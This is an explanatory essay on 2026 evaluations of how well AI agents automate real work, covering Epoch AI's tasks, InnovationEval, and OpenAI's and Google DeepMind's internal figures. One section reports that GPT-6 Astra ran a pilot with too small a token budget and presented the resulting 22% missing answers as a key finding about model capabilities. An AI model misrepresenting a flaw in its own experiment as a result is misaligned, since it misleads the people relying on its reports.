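In February 2026, Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, gave AI agents three tasks from his job that he expected them to find hard. The agents failed all three, though he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. Epoch then expanded the idea into the Epoch Automation Reports, a collection of tasks that its staff do regularly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarises the results.

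Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee. It got one attempt and no human help, so it had to find relevant information itself and, unlike an employee, couldn't ask a colleague what the finished work should look like.

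Epoch AI scored each result against a rubric, a list of the criteria it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, and Hong and colleagues report that the work on every task would have been rejected or revised if a person had submitted it. By comparison, Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier.

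The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgment or learning a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style, but it put too much information into one chart to communicate well. A staff designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

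This comparison is more informative than the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, because the same models worked to one organisation's standards. It still can't isolate the effect of clear instructions, because coding and graphic design are different subjects and AI developers have put much more effort into training models to code.

### A pilot experiment with a bad setting

For one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small pilot experiment on other AI models. It set too low a limit on how much text the models could produce (the token budget), and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' capabilities.

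Suppose a model attempts 100 questions, runs out of tokens on 22 and answers 60 of the other 78 correctly. It was right on 77% of the questions it answered, but its score is only 60% if blanks count as wrong. The token limit causes this 17-point difference, but it looks like a weakness in reasoning. A model that writes more before it answers would also lose more points, so the experiment could rank the models wrongly.

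This mistake is an example of weak elicitation, and human evaluators sometimes make it too. But a researcher who saw that more than a fifth of the answers were missing should have rerun some of the questions with a larger budget. An automatic grader that checked only whether the code ran and the percentages were correct could easily miss the problem. To catch it, someone would have had to anticipate the mistake and write a test for it.

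Epoch AI also tested whether agents could carry out a whole research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes early results from InnovationEval, in which agents try to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper they have never seen. In the human-made technique, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the human technique's performance gain, even though they ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

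InnovationEval has covered only one technique so far, but it shows that a task with a clear measure of success can still be hard. The agents had a number to improve, as METR's participants did when they used AI to speed up a script, but unlike those participants, the agents had to find a new method without human guidance.

### Why 65% of a rubric can mean no finished work

Suppose a task has ten criteria and a model has the same, independent chance of meeting each one. The chance of meeting all ten is then the average score raised to the tenth power:

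| Average score | Chance of meeting all ten criteria |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

An average score of 65% is therefore possible even when none of the work is acceptable. Most of the rise in acceptable work comes after the average passes 80%, so scores could rise steadily for a long time with little practical effect before the work suddenly becomes usable.

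Real criteria are neither independent nor equally hard. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may have met mostly the easier ones. For example, models can suggest promising research directions but struggle to turn them into experiments that someone could run. The remaining 35% of the criteria may therefore take much longer to meet than the first 65% did.

Astra's partial and full success rates were closer on Agents' Last Exam than on Epoch AI's tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, it averaged 59% with partial credit and fully passed 34% of the tasks. On Epoch AI's tasks, it averaged higher but fully passed none, so its work on every task must have had some fault.

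AI work that fails the standard can still save time. If a report takes ten hours by hand, and the AI's draft needs one hour of checking and three of repairs, the draft saves six hours. But if the AI has misread a faulty experiment, someone may have to run the experiment again and rewrite the conclusions, even if the mistake violates only one or two criteria. The share of criteria met doesn't distinguish between these cases.

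*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) gives an example of AI mistakes that were quick to fix. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless. When Mollick complained, Fable produced a childish game about ringing bells, and it needed more feedback before the result was good. Each correction took the AI minutes, but it had not noticed any of the problems itself. Mollick thinks the finished website would have taken people months.

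Under Epoch AI's rule of one attempt and no help, the joyless version would have been the final result. However, Mollick chose the projects and judged the results without a fixed standard, so his experience shows what is possible but not how often it happens. He also rated Fable's business plan as highly as good work by a team of MBA students, but he stopped the experiment before finding out whether Fable could run the business.

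### How the choice of tasks and graders affects the result

Epoch AI dropped basic chart-making from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. The organisation now partly automates this step in its daily work. Leaving the task out lowers the models' average scores, but only slightly. If Fable had scored 100% on it as a twelfth, equally weighted task, its average would have risen from 65% to about 68%.

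Removing tasks has a much larger effect on the finding that no work was acceptable. If Epoch AI drops every task that AI learns to do, the remaining tasks will always be ones that AI fails, however many others it has taken over. The evaluation is useful for finding out which of Epoch AI's work AI still can't do, but to measure progress, the organisation would have to keep counting the tasks it removes.

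Eleven tasks is also a very small sample. If the tasks were independent, a model that produced acceptable work 20% of the time would still fail all 11 about 9% of the time.

Epoch AI's staff set the standard for work like their own. This helps because they know what they need and would have to use the result. They may also be biased, either because they prefer their own style or because they are reluctant to conclude that a machine can do their job. The chart task is some evidence against such reluctance, since they handed over work once the AI was good enough.

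Some first drafts by employees would presumably also come back with comments, as did some of the human code that METR's maintainers reviewed, so "rejected or revised" covers both useless work and work of ordinary quality. Epoch AI could distinguish the two by having colleagues grade first drafts by employees and by AI without knowing who wrote them.

### Results for the newest models

On 17 November, Hong published results for six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard for employees, even though these two lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index. Fable 5.1 had scored 166 in October. Part of the increase may come from a new method of calculating the index, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates to 4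 November.

The newer models may still have been better at the tasks than their predecessors, because a model could go from meeting 65% of the criteria to meeting 90% and still fall short of the standard on most tasks. The October results also provide a little evidence about ranking. Astra was three points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index but roughly tied with it on Epoch AI's tasks, though 11 tasks are too few to detect a small difference.

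### What OpenAI's agents finish without help

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how much coding agents speed up the company's own research. OpenAI looked at work its researchers had delegated to agents, whereas Epoch AI gave every model a fixed set of tasks. OpenAI estimated how long a person would have needed for each task and how often agents completed the tasks without human intervention. The table uses figures from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

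| Estimated time for a person | Finished unaided, March 2026 | Finished unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success depended more on the kind of task than on its length. They succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks in writing code to run models for users. An agent's general coding score could therefore be a poor guide to how well it writes this kind of code.

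*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the 25% figure as a 75% failure rate. This is too harsh, because the 75% covers all tasks that agents didn't finish unaided, including any they finished after one correction from a researcher.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) makes clear that the figures cover only delegated tasks. Researchers probably keep the tasks they expect an agent to fail, so the success rate for all research tasks of the same length is probably lower. The choice of tasks can also hide progress. Suppose researchers delegated 100 tasks in March and agents finished 23. In October, they delegated 100 similar tasks and 100 harder ones, and agents finished 70 of the similar tasks and 22 of the harder ones. The overall success rate would be 46%, only double March's, even though the success rate on the original kind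 of task had tripled.

Usefulness can also grow faster than the success rate. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, prompting and checking the agent takes half an hour, and the person does the whole task themselves if the agent fails. At a 23% success rate, the agent saves an average of 0.23 × 3 − 0.5 hours, or about 11 minutes. If the success rate doubles to 46%, it saves about 53 minutes, almost five times as much. This calculation leaves out the cost of the agents, and Udinmwen reports that some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of AI a day.

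OpenAI produced all these estimates itself, and it has a reason to present them favourably because it sells agents. But it also published the low success rate for serving code, and Udinmwen quotes its view that "humans are still central to AI development".

### OpenAI's figures as a time horizon

OpenAI's estimates can be compared with METR's time horizons because both relate an agent's success to the time a person would need. If the two groups of tasks are treated as jobs of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, fitting METR's curve to their success rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon would then have doubled about every five months, close to the 143 days that METR measured on its own tasks for models from 2024. Four success rates are too few for a precise estimate, and researchers may have changed what they delegated, but the calculation gives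 no sign that progress was slower on OpenAI's own work than on METR's tests.

METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 14 times the March figure for OpenAI's agents. Part of this difference probably comes from whose time each organisation counted. METR's contractors, who were new to the code, took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. If OpenAI estimated how long its own researchers would need, a ratio like that could explain the whole difference. The difference could also come from messier tasks at OpenAI, differences between the models or the large uncertainty in METR's estimate.

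### Google DeepMind's code changes

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of the code changes it counted still needed a person to steer the AI or contribute to the work, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company found no significant speed-up in its overall AI progress.

OpenAI's agents needed help with about 54% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, but Google DeepMind's 88% doesn't mean that its agents were less capable. OpenAI counted only work that researchers had chosen to delegate, while Google DeepMind's figure covers code changes more generally. The 88% also includes both changes that needed a brief instruction and changes that a person largely wrote.

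The 88% also does not measure how much human work remains. If a programmer used to spend two hours on a change and now spends ten minutes directing an agent, the change still needs a person but takes 92% less of the programmer's time. An agent can also write every line of a change and save almost no time, if someone has to spend two hours explaining and checking it. The share of code that AI writes can therefore be a very poor measure of how much work it takes over.
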